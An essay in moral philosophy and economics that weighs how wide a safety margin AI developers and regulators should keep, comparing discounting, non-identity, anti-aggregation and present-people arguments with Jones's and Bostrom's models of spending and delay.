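Killing a healthy man to give his organs to five dying patients would leave four more people alive, but few surgeons think they should do it. People aren't always required, or even permitted, to bring about the better outcome. Many philosophers who apply this principle to future generations agree that people born in 2300 matter, but deny that total welfare alone determines how wide a safety margin should be.

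### Permission to favour one's own projects

If the sum did settle it, we would have to give up a great deal. In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey calculated how much a country should save if it weighted every generation's welfare equally, and admitted that the answer was far above what anyone would normally suggest. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that utilitarianism would also put the far future ahead of people now in extreme poverty. He cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks utilitarianism could even favour moving money from today's poor to today's rich, because the rich earn higher returns and the extra growth would benefit later generations.

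Partly to avoid such demands, many philosophers accept an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give your own life and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial standpoint. The simplest version multiplies your own interests by a fixed number. If the AI engineer with the bonus may count his own life as heavily as 1,000 strangers' lives, he may refuse to die to save 999 of them. But this does little to protect him from the claims of future people. If 10<sup>17</sup> people could still be born, lowering the chance of extinction by one in nine billion saves about 11 million lives in expectation, so he would still have to give up everything to do it. To be allowed to keep his life, he needs a limit on the total sacrifice morality can require of him.

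Greaves and MacAskill reply that such permissions no longer hold when enough is at stake, just as a promise to meet a friend no longer binds us when breaking it would save a city. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls this the Stakes Principle and thinks it is false. He uses a case from T. M. Scanlon in which Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. The only way to free him within the hour is to interrupt a World Cup match. Many people think we should rescue him however many viewers are watching, even though with enough viewers the total lost enjoyment must exceed his pain. So raising the total at stake doesn't always change what we ought to do. But the case doesn't show that a developer may disregard a danger to everyone, because someone who dies in an AI catastrophe loses far more than a viewer who misses some football.

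A prerogative permits people to refuse sacrifices, and it is much harder to extend it to endangering others. With the multiplier alone, the engineer would be allowed to kill 999 strangers to save himself, so the prerogative needs a separate rule against causing harm. Under that rule, a company that trains a dangerous model is in a different position from a passer-by who declines to join a rescue, and it can't narrow its safety margin simply because the margin is expensive. Its owners and staff could more plausibly refuse to spend everything they have on defending the world against other companies' models.

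Companies often argue that if they held back, a less careful rival would build the same system. Anyone who judges actions by total harm has to take this argument seriously, since holding back might not reduce the harm. The argument is a weaker excuse under a rule against causing harm, because a hired killer breaks that rule even if the client would otherwise have hired someone else.

It is also doubtful that a large institution has such permissions at all. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case for giving great weight to the far future may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. That fits the reason for having such permissions, which is that people, unlike ministries, have their own lives to lead.

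### Duties to nearer generations

Partiality can also extend across generations. Most of us think parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) summarizes another paper by Mogensen, which applies this idea to humanity as a whole. On this argument, the people now alive, as a group, have a stronger duty to their closer kin than to more distant descendants, so a policy that concerns the whole world may give later generations less weight. Time is only a rough guide to kinship. Two sisters born ten years apart are equally close kin to their parents, so this argument gives no reason to favour the elder.

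Lloyd defends the bolder claim that nearness in time in itself always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. This is a form of pure time preference. He imagines a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker with two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other a town of 6,000 in seventy years. She can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the 5,000.

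Economists usually express pure time preference as a yearly rate. At 1 percent a year, the weight of a harm t years away is divided by 1.01 to the power t. A death in 100 years has 37 percent of the weight of a death today, and a death in 500 years has 0.7 percent. A billion deaths roughly 2,080 years from now have the same weight as one death today. The discount applies to the death itself, even if we are certain that the person will exist and will be no richer than we are. The multiplier that Growiec and Prettner derived from extinction risk has the same mathematical form, but it accounts for the chance that nobody will be alive by then.

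A discount rate of 1 percent a year would greatly shrink the safety margin. With a constant population, all future years together would be worth only 100 present ones. A six-week delay that was as bad as losing six weeks of human existence would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least one in 870. On the neutral view, with a billion years ahead, a reduction of one in nine billion would be enough.

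Some survey evidence suggests that people do discount in this way. In a 2003 study that Lloyd discusses, the psychologist Shane Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as one that saves 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. Yet 64 percent of his respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. Lloyd thinks the two results are compatible, because people can regard two deaths as equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. That is possible, but Frederick warned that people may have doubted that the distant programme would work as promised, in which case their answers would reflect uncertainty and not pure time preference.

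The standard objection to caring less about future people is that when someone lives has no moral importance in itself. The political theorist Simon Caney compares a person's location in time with race or gender. A government may put someone first because she is in greater need or more deserving, but her date of birth alone is no reason to do so. Gregory Kavka argued similarly that if we shouldn't care less about someone because she lives 5,000 miles away, we shouldn't care less because she lives a century from now.

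Lloyd answers that nearness in time is a relationship, like friendship or shared nationality, and relationships can create special duties. At any moment, a person can still affect a certain set of events. In five days' time, the woman in the bunker and the people of the nearer town will have almost the same set, so they share the burden of dealing with whatever happens over the coming decades. By the time the second missile is due, the people of the other town can do nothing about those decades. This doesn't commit Lloyd to caring less about distant places when lives are at risk, because two people in different countries on the same date share equally large sets of events with her.

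This seems a rather thin basis for a special duty. Friends share a history, but on Lloyd's account you have this relationship with every adult on Earth, including people you will never hear of. His argument also can't explain why we should save a baby today before a baby in seventy years because, as Lloyd accepts, it covers only those who have moral duties themselves. He also admits that he doesn't yet know how to define the overlap between two people's sets. Caney's objection still looks stronger, though Lloyd has shown that it needs more argument than its supporters usually give.

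Lloyd rejects a constant rate because he thinks it absurd that one death today could ever outweigh a billion deaths, however distant. He proposes instead that the weight of later lives falls at first and then levels off above zero, because he thinks we owe everyone some help, even people with whom we have no special relationship. He then asks how little weight distant lives must have for a donor to put today's poor first. In the figures he uses, $3,500 given to a malaria charity saves one life, and on the most favourable estimate the same sum spent on preventing engineered plagues adds 500 future lives. The malaria charity is therefore the better choice if distant lives have less than about one five-hundredth of the weight of present ones, and Lloyd finds it reasonably plausible that they do. This threshold depends heavily on the estimate used, and would be one in 25,000 with Greaves and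 MacAskill's figure of 14 cents a life for the early asteroid search.

A floor of one in 500 on the weight given to future years makes little difference to an AI safety margin. A billion years at that weight are still worth two million present years, so a six-week delay would be justified if it cut the risk by about one in 17 million. Pure time preference therefore yields a narrow margin only if the weight keeps falling towards zero, the version Lloyd finds absurd.

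Levelling off also means that priorities can reverse as time passes. Suppose the missile threatening 5,000 people is due in 50 years and the one threatening 6,000 in 70, and a life has a weight of 0.5 at 20 years, 0.30 at 50 and 0.28 at 70. Today the woman should save the 6,000, since their weighted total is 1,680 and that of the 5,000 is 1,500. If she waits 50 years, the 5,000 have full weight and the 6,000 only half, so she should save the 5,000. Lloyd argues that other special duties behave like this. A man may have reason to commit his charitable giving permanently to a museum of his wife's archaeology, even if he knows he will later be widowed and marry a cancer researcher. A regulator who discounts in this way would have reason to bind her successors to a margin that protects later people. Growiec and Prettner also favour binding agreements, including international coordination on AI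 safety, but their reason is that growing danger makes societies more short-sighted.

All this concerns the duty to save, but an AI developer may cause the catastrophe. Lloyd points out that friendship strengthens the duty not to harm as well as the duty to help, since most people think it takes more strangers' lives to justify sacrificing a friend than a stranger. If nearness in time works the same way, harming people in the distant future is easier to justify than harming people now. Some people he spoke to would discount the duty not to kill even more steeply than the duty to save, and he leaves the question open.

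That is hard to accept. If someone plants a bomb under a school with a fuse that burns for a century, and it kills 100 children, a 1 percent annual discount rate makes this equivalent to killing 37 children today. But the length of the fuse surely doesn't make the bombing less wrong. Even if special duties justify giving less aid to future people, they give a developer little excuse for building something that it expects to kill people later.

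### The Risky Policy

Even without any discount, it is puzzling how we could harm people in the distant future at all. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a community that must choose between two energy policies, both safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the Risky Policy, which makes people somewhat better off over the next century and buries nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for the next few hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases the radiation, which gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about 40. They have no symptoms before then, and their lives are well worth living.

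The community seems to have done something terribly wrong to these people. But the choice of policy also affected who was born. It changed where people worked, whom they met and when they had children, and a child conceived a month later would have been a different child. After a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy, so the victims can't say that the Risky Policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Curran describes the general difficulty in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. People seem unable to claim our help on the basis of their welfare if that help would change who exists and their lives would be worth living without it.

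Suppose a company releases an AI system that runs water supplies and hospitals safely for two centuries, then fails and kills thousands. Such a widely used system would have affected when nearly everyone's ancestors met, so the people it killed would never have existed without its release.

Parfit's answer was that a choice can be bad without being worse for anybody. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse if those who live fare worse than the people who would otherwise have lived. This explains what is wrong with the Risky Policy by comparing outcomes, but many people feel that it leaves out the victims' grievance.

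Contractualists try to account for that grievance. On Scanlon's theory, an act is right only if it is allowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on the basis of what it would mean for her, and we compare objections one at a time instead of adding them up. In 2003 the philosopher Rahul Kumar argued that on such a theory you can wrong someone without making her worse off. If a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian, she is unhurt but can still complain about how he drove. The principle he broke protects anyone who might be on the pavement, whether or not he knows who that is. Similarly, whoever lives near the waste can complain that the community risked her life for a small rise in its standard of living when a safer policy was available.

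Parfit had already considered whether the policy violates the victims' rights, and suggested that people who are glad to be alive might waive those rights. But being glad of an outcome isn't the same as consenting to what led to it. In James Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes. He is glad he wasn't on it, but the airline still wronged him. Kumar's answer seems right, but it leaves open how bad the wrong is when the victim has, on balance, lost nothing.

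On this answer, it matters a great deal whether someone causes a catastrophe or fails to prevent one. The victims' complaint is that somebody put them in danger. If the waste had been a natural deposit that the community could have cleaned up, their complaint would have to be that the community didn't help them, which is harder to argue when helping would have meant they were never born. Mogensen uses the same problem to argue that even if the far future is by far the most valuable thing our choices affect, we may have no duty to put it first.

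Contractualism can require an AI developer to keep a very wide safety margin when harm is likely and each person's gain is small. Small benefits to users, however many users there are, would not justify a system that the company expects to kill somebody in 2200. Unexpectedly, the same reasoning gives no weight to the future lives that extinction would prevent. If AI killed everyone in 2040, each person alive then would have a complaint, but the people who might have lived in 2300 would have none, because they would never exist. Losing the billion years of future that Parfit describes would therefore not add to the developer's duties.

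### Many small claims against one large claim

The Risky Policy killed people, whereas a developer's model usually has only a small chance of doing so. Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025) examines how strong people's claims are when we can only slightly reduce their risk. She sets aside the non-identity problem and grants that future people have the same kind of claims as everyone else.

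In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay for an operation for ten patients, who will almost certainly live if they have it and will certainly die if they don't. He can instead fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million, whose people face a one in a million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all. His money would halve that risk. This saves 50 lives in expectation, so someone who maximizes expected value would let the ten patients die.

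Curran thinks Arthur should save the patients. Many people refuse to add up small claims to outweigh a large one, as when they choose to rescue Jones. Curran gives two reasons for this refusal. Nobody experiences the sum of a million inconveniences, and it seems disrespectful to tell a dying man that a very large number of headaches outweighs his claim. Some philosophers therefore never add up claims. Others do so only when the claims are close enough in strength, so that saving ten people from paralysis can outweigh saving one from death.

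Curran proposes a test, based on Alex Voorhoeve's work, for which claims are close enough. A smaller harm counts against a greater one only if you would be allowed to let a stranger suffer the greater harm to avoid the smaller one yourself. You can't let someone die to avoid a sore throat, so sore throats never count against deaths. Suppose Harry sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. He clearly ought to cross, even though there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. A tiny risk of death therefore doesn't count against a near-certain death either. Halving Arthur's one in a million risk lowers each citizen's chance of dying by only one in two million, so on this test the citizens' claims can't be added up against the patients' claims.

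That argument is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Someone might object that what matters is who actually dies. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard will die unless he gets all five. Giving one dose each to five other people would instead protect them from a fatal disease that exactly one of them will otherwise catch. Bernard has by far the strongest claim if we compare prospects, because each of the others has only a one in five chance of dying. If we compare outcomes, the claims are tied, since one person dies either way and it doesn't matter that we can't yet tell which of the five it would be.

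Curran argues that Arthur can't justify the research to the patients by pointing to the 50 people it will save, because there are no such people. If the citizens' risks were independent, like the risk of a common illness, Arthur could reasonably expect about 50 fewer deaths. But an AI catastrophe kills all of them or none of them, so there is no possible outcome in which exactly 50 people die. He can instead offer 100 million claims against death, each reduced by 99.99995 percent because the research is so unlikely to make the difference. If he funds it, he can be almost certain that ten people will die and that the research will save nobody.

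Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, finds a similar conflict for a range of theories that forbid or limit adding up claims. These theories don't treat future people as less important. The citizens in Curran's example face the danger within their own lifetimes, and their claims are weak only because Arthur can do so little for each of them.

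Curran's treatment of linked risks is the most questionable step in her argument. It implies that Arthur may have good reason to prevent 50 scattered deaths but hardly any to remove a one in two million chance of losing the whole country, although the expected number of deaths is the same. Most people who think about catastrophes believe that, if anything, the reason to remove the risk to the country is stronger. Curran answers that an expected number matters only when it reflects what we can really expect to happen. This is coherent, but it makes it easiest to neglect the disasters that would kill the most people.

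She raises a similar difficulty herself. In her example, a volcano has a 0.05 percent chance of killing all 10 million people in a city, and an engineering project would protect them. The same money could instead treat one dying man, Donald. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, and almost everyone thinks a government should build it, yet her argument favours treating Donald.

Her first reply is to judge a whole programme of precautions together. A single project will probably save nobody, but a country that protects itself against many floods, earthquakes and eruptions can be fairly sure of saving people eventually. If the risks are independent and each is 0.05 percent, about 9,200 projects would give a 99 percent chance that at least one is needed. Arthur would have to make more than nine million donations like his to be as confident, so she thinks this reply doesn't extend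 to AI catastrophes. Her second reply is that evacuation plans and earthquake-resistant buildings are known to work when disaster comes, whereas we have little reliable control over the far future.

Curran admits that judging by programmes has drawbacks. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems worth having, but it falls short of the near-certainty that the strictest theories require. Someone could also justify a useless project by attaching it to a successful programme. She concludes in her earlier paper that readers could take the conflict as evidence against refusing to add up claims, and that there may be no consistent theory under which we should save the man with the large claim and can also guard against catastrophes.

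Her argument is much weaker against safety margins that would reduce the risk substantially. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Suppose that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a law binding all developers would halve the chance of it. Each person's chance of being killed would fall by one in twelve. Harry could certainly refuse to cross a road if he had a one in twelve chance of being killed, so the claims of all eight billion people do count against a patient's. By contrast, a delay that lowers the risk by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 people now alive in expectation, but Harry would probably have to run a risk that small for the child. On Curran's test, the delay would be wrong if even one identified patient died because of it.

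That conclusion assumes the developer is choosing whom to help, and Curran applies her argument only to duties to help. But releasing the model to save the patient would impose the risk on everyone. Her measure of a claim depends only on how much better or worse off someone would be, so it doesn't itself distinguish failing to help from imposing a risk. She also uses it for imposed risks when she explains why a tiny chance of a plane crashing on an islander doesn't rule out a new flight path. Someone who gives extra weight to not causing harm would ask for a wider margin than that conclusion supports, but would still have to allow some risk, because forbidding all risk would rule out even driving an ambulance.

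Her point about programmes also applies to the developer's own releases. If a company makes a thousand releases, each of which saves one patient and has a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, it can defend each one on Curran's test. Together they expose everyone to a risk of about 1 percent, which Harry could plausibly refuse to accept. Anyone who allows claims of that strength to add up would then have to side with the eight billion people at risk over the thousand patients. The company therefore has to set its safety margin for the whole series of models it expects to release.

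## Setting the margin by the interests of people alive today

Some people hold the present-people view, which says we should judge a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction would still be terrible because it would kill all 8.3 billion of us, but the absence of future generations would not make it worse.

The philosophical case starts from the idea that an event can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. A woman who dies in an AI catastrophe loses the rest of her life, but never being conceived is not a loss to anybody. Philosophers call views built on this idea person-affecting. Some of these views also count future people who will exist whatever we choose. That makes little difference here, because a decision about advanced AI would soon change who is born, as the choice of energy policy did in Parfit's example.

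The political case doesn't require anyone to accept that philosophy. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that most people care only to a limited extent whether future generations exist. Voters would therefore reject a government that treated the absence of those generations as an overwhelming loss, since it would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that gave the far future full weight. They think governments should also fund measures that mainly benefit future generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them.

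Governments do plan for the distant future in some cases, such as nuclear waste stores that should stay sealed long after every present voter has died. But most public spending goes to people alive now, and a safety margin that officials could justify to those people alone would be much easier to defend in an election.

A safety margin set by the interests of people alive today can be wide or narrow, even though it leaves out nearly everyone who might be saved. Its width depends on what AI would do for them and on whether they would give up money or time for the margin.

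### Paying for safety

Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and the world population will stay under nine billion until 2035. They conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

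American agencies already value preventing one expected death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). He calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Because this spending would protect all of a person's remaining years, he spreads the cost over time. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year could be justified. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic,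 which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

A willingness to pay $100,000 justifies spending it only if the measures work, so Jones built a model in which spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns. The danger arrives once, after a number of years, and people choose how much to spend each year until then. The model places no value on future generations.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
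|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk if nobody spends anything | 1 percent | 0 to 2 percent |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50 percent | 0 to 100 percent |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50 percent | 0 to 99 percent |
| Value of an average remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

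At the baseline values, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. If the starting risk is only 0.5 percent, the best level is 8.3 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each quantity at random from its range. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations. For the United States, 1 percent of GDP is about $850 a person each year.

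In a third of the simulations, though, the best level of spending was zero. This happens when, roughly, ξ × T × W < 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP per person. Ten years from now, an average remaining life will be worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms. The baseline risk is 1 percent, and 1 percent of 120 is 1.2. Only half the risk is removable, so W is 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the product is 3, well above the cut-off. The product would fall to 0.6 if spending were a fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the starting risk were 0.1 percent, and in either case people should spend nothing.

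The effectiveness of spending is the weakest number in the model. Nobody knows what share of the risk a year's GDP would remove, so the model draws it evenly from 0 to 99 percent. The 8.1 percent is also an average of the spending levels that would be best in each simulated world if people knew which world they were in. A government that doesn't know should choose a single budget that does well across all of them, which may not be the average. Still, on this argument, a moderate risk and moderately useful measures are enough to support spending far more than $850 a person.

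The companies would not spend such sums on their own either. Jones points out that their decisions greatly affect outsiders, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

The same method can put a dollar value on small improvements in safety. Lowering an American's chance of death by one in 100,000 is worth about $100 to her. A safety measure that achieves this for less than $100 per person, and has no other effects, is worth having even for someone who cares only about people alive today. A delay, however, also postpones the benefits of AI.

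### Riches and longer lives

Jones had considered those benefits earlier, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year it runs, and he asks how long people should keep it running. He says the risk figure is made up.

He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of average consumption. Running the AI for one more year therefore costs 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, and brings a gain of 10 percent. As people grow richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

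How soon they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility). People should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer and give them a 33 percent chance of extinction. When it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, by which time they would be 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. When it is 3, the acceptable risk is 2 percent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, the expected loss in the first year is 12 percent and the gain is still 10, so nobody should switch it on, even with log utility.

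The big drop between 1 and 2 happens because well-being has a ceiling when risk aversion is above 1. With risk aversion of 2 and Jones's other figures, an average American's well-being is 6 on a scale that ends at 7. Unlimited wealth could raise it by only one point. Compared with staying at today's level, even getting that wealth instantly would therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction.

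Jones also considered a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at the outset or raises growth to 10 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk was again about 33 percent with log utility, and about 2 percent or less when risk aversion was 2 or 3. But if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk rose to about 25 percent, even with risk aversion of 3.

Longer life makes such a difference because, as Jones puts it, the gain is in the same units as the loss. Extra years of good health lose their value much more slowly than extra goods, such as a second car. If people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and also discount later years by 1 percent, their remaining life is worth 50 years. Halving the death rate raises that to about 67. A three in four chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so the cut-off in this simple calculation is 25 percent, even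 without any gain in wealth.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom took this idea much further. In 2003 he argued that a utilitarian should accept even enormous delays to make humanity's survival more likely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he left future generations aside and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette and thinks it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die anyway.

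People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly chance of death of about 0.07 percent. If superintelligence could keep everyone that healthy for good, their average remaining life would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now gives people a longer expected life than never launching it if

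(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. A version that allows for quality of life is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 97 percent figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would be 33 percent. The 97 percent figure also assumes that people care as much about a year in the 2900s as about next year. If they discount later years of their own lives by 3 percent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years lived now, 40 years are worth 18, and the cut-off falls to 44 percent.

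### How long to wait

The choice between now and never is artificial, because people could also launch later, when the system is safer. Bostrom's next model includes this option. The chance of disaster starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year as safety research continues. Meanwhile, people go on dying at a rate of one in 40 a year. If the launch comes after t years, a person's expected remaining life is

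40(1 − e<sup>−t/40</sup>) + 1,400e<sup>−t/40</sup>(1 − p₀(1 − g)<sup>t</sup>)

The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years she would then gain.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk that the launch kills everyone by more than it raises the chance of dying beforehand. The two balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after launch, r is −ln(1 − g), and g is the fraction by which research cuts the risk each year. If g is 10 percent, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent.

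The table applies his formulas to that rate of progress. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that the second and later rows use a discount instead of equal weight.

| Assumption | Best delay if the risk starts at 20 percent | Best delay if it starts at 50 percent | Risk left at launch, from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19 percent |
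| People discount later years by 3 percent a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15 percent |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25 percent |
| People are mildly averse to gambling with years of life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21 percent |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that people hope to gain, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. But if life is better after the launch, people have a reason to launch earlier, and discounting shortens the delay because impatient people want the better life sooner. If life after the launch is twice as good and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, people who discount by 3 percent should still wait about three and a half years, because they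 have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

The last row reflects that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying instantly. Bostrom takes his main figure for this kind of risk aversion, 0.26, from studies in health economics. This figure measures how fast extra years lose their value, so we can't compare it directly with Jones's figures, which are about consumption.

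The best delay is longer when safety research makes moderate progress than when progress is very fast or very slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and every year counts equally, the best delay is 9.4 years when research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and 20 months when it cuts the risk by 90 percent a year. When research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer. A regulator who counted future generations would instead treat slow progress as a reason to wait longer, and could wait for centuries.

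People alive today also have different interests. Under the same assumptions, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. The best delay is therefore shorter if a government gives extra weight to people who are badly off. His more elaborate models, which include staged pauses and safety tests, still mostly give delays of months or a few years.

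### Sixteen months of deaths

About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 83 million in about 16 months. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to the same number of expected deaths among the 8.3 billion people now alive. If a successful launch would end all death, someone who considers only people alive today should accept a 16-month delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least one percentage point.

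On this assumption, a six-week delay would lead to 7.1 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by about one in 1,200 to be worthwhile. A delay that lowers the risk by one in 100,000 would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than half a day. For a neutral regulator who expects humanity to last a billion years, a reduction of one in nine billion was enough to justify the six-week delay.

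This conversion sets an upper limit on the harm from waiting, because no AI system will abolish death. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would justify more than 13 years of delay, and a six-week delay would need to lower the risk by only about one in 12,000. The years needed for clinical trials are a much weaker reason to reduce the estimated harm, because starting the trials six weeks later will normally make new treatments arrive six weeks later too.

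The conversion also explains how Jones can support a wide margin and Bostrom a narrow one while both count only people alive today. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much money to spend on making it safer. This spending does not delay AI, so nobody dies waiting for the cures it might bring. If AI would give people centuries of life, they should spend even more on surviving its arrival. Someone who accepts both models should therefore favour a large safety budget and fairly short delays.

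### Objections to the surgery comparison

The most damaging objection is that AI might extend life by far less than 1,400 years. In Bostrom's delay model, suppose that the risk starts at 20 percent, research cuts it by 10 percent a year, and every year of life counts equally. The best delay is 8 months if a successful launch would give people 1,400 years, but almost 11 years if it would give them 60, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6 percent. Superintelligence might well find a cure for ageing, but nobody has shown that it would, or that everyone would receive it.

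Medicine might also make progress without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would change the answer a great deal. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he suggests that they might reasonably wait 50 years, since they would decline no more in that time than they now do in under ten years. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away.

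Adding up years without regard to who gets them creates a different problem. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the others 1,400 years would then satisfy the first inequality, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. If nobody knows who will survive, each person faces the same gamble as before, so a defender can say that everybody's prospects improve. But this is hard to justify to the people who would die, particularly if the rich could expect to survive.

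In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out most of what living people want. He thinks most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He may be right, though surveys about such remote possibilities would be hard to interpret, and the same people might answer differently after a cancer diagnosis. He also cares about future generations, which a calculation of his expected years of life can't include.

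Bostrom argues that concern for other people roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they may want an earlier one for hers. This is plausible for living relatives. It doesn't apply to the wish that one's family, country or species should continue, because people living in 2300 won't need a cure today and so have no matching reason to want an earlier launch.

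Even a modest wish of this kind has a large effect. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 percent, research cuts it by 10 percent a year, and people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. In Bostrom's simple model, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 6 percent instead of 19. In Jones's model, adding a future population only as large as today's nearly doubles the best level of spending, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. A strict supporter of the present-people view can count such wishes as interests of the living. But she must then accept that extinction would be no loss if everyone stopped caring about posterity, which many people would find hard to believe.

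Bostrom considers only existing people and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. He adds that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, that a badly designed pause could make things worse, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström sees the restriction to existing people as a way of avoiding responsibility, and fears that policymakers will take the results literally. The first criticism seems unfair, since Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's title, abstract and conclusion. The fear is more reasonable, because readers can remember the comparison with surgery more easily than the assumption behind it.

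Surgery also requires consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A dying patient could reply that she never consented to the delay. Her complaint has some force, but under a rule against causing harm, withholding a possible cure is different from exposing her unwilling neighbour to a deadly risk. A majority vote would still impose that risk on everyone who voted against it. It would also exclude young children, who generally have more years to lose than the adults voting on their behalf.

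## Guarding against the worst case

All the calculations so far depend on an estimate of how much a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe, and under deep uncertainty there is no agreed estimate. The precautionary view is an attempt to set a safety margin without one. On this view, if launching an AI system could realistically end in human extinction, a regulator should guard against that outcome first, and the developer should have to show that the launch is safe.

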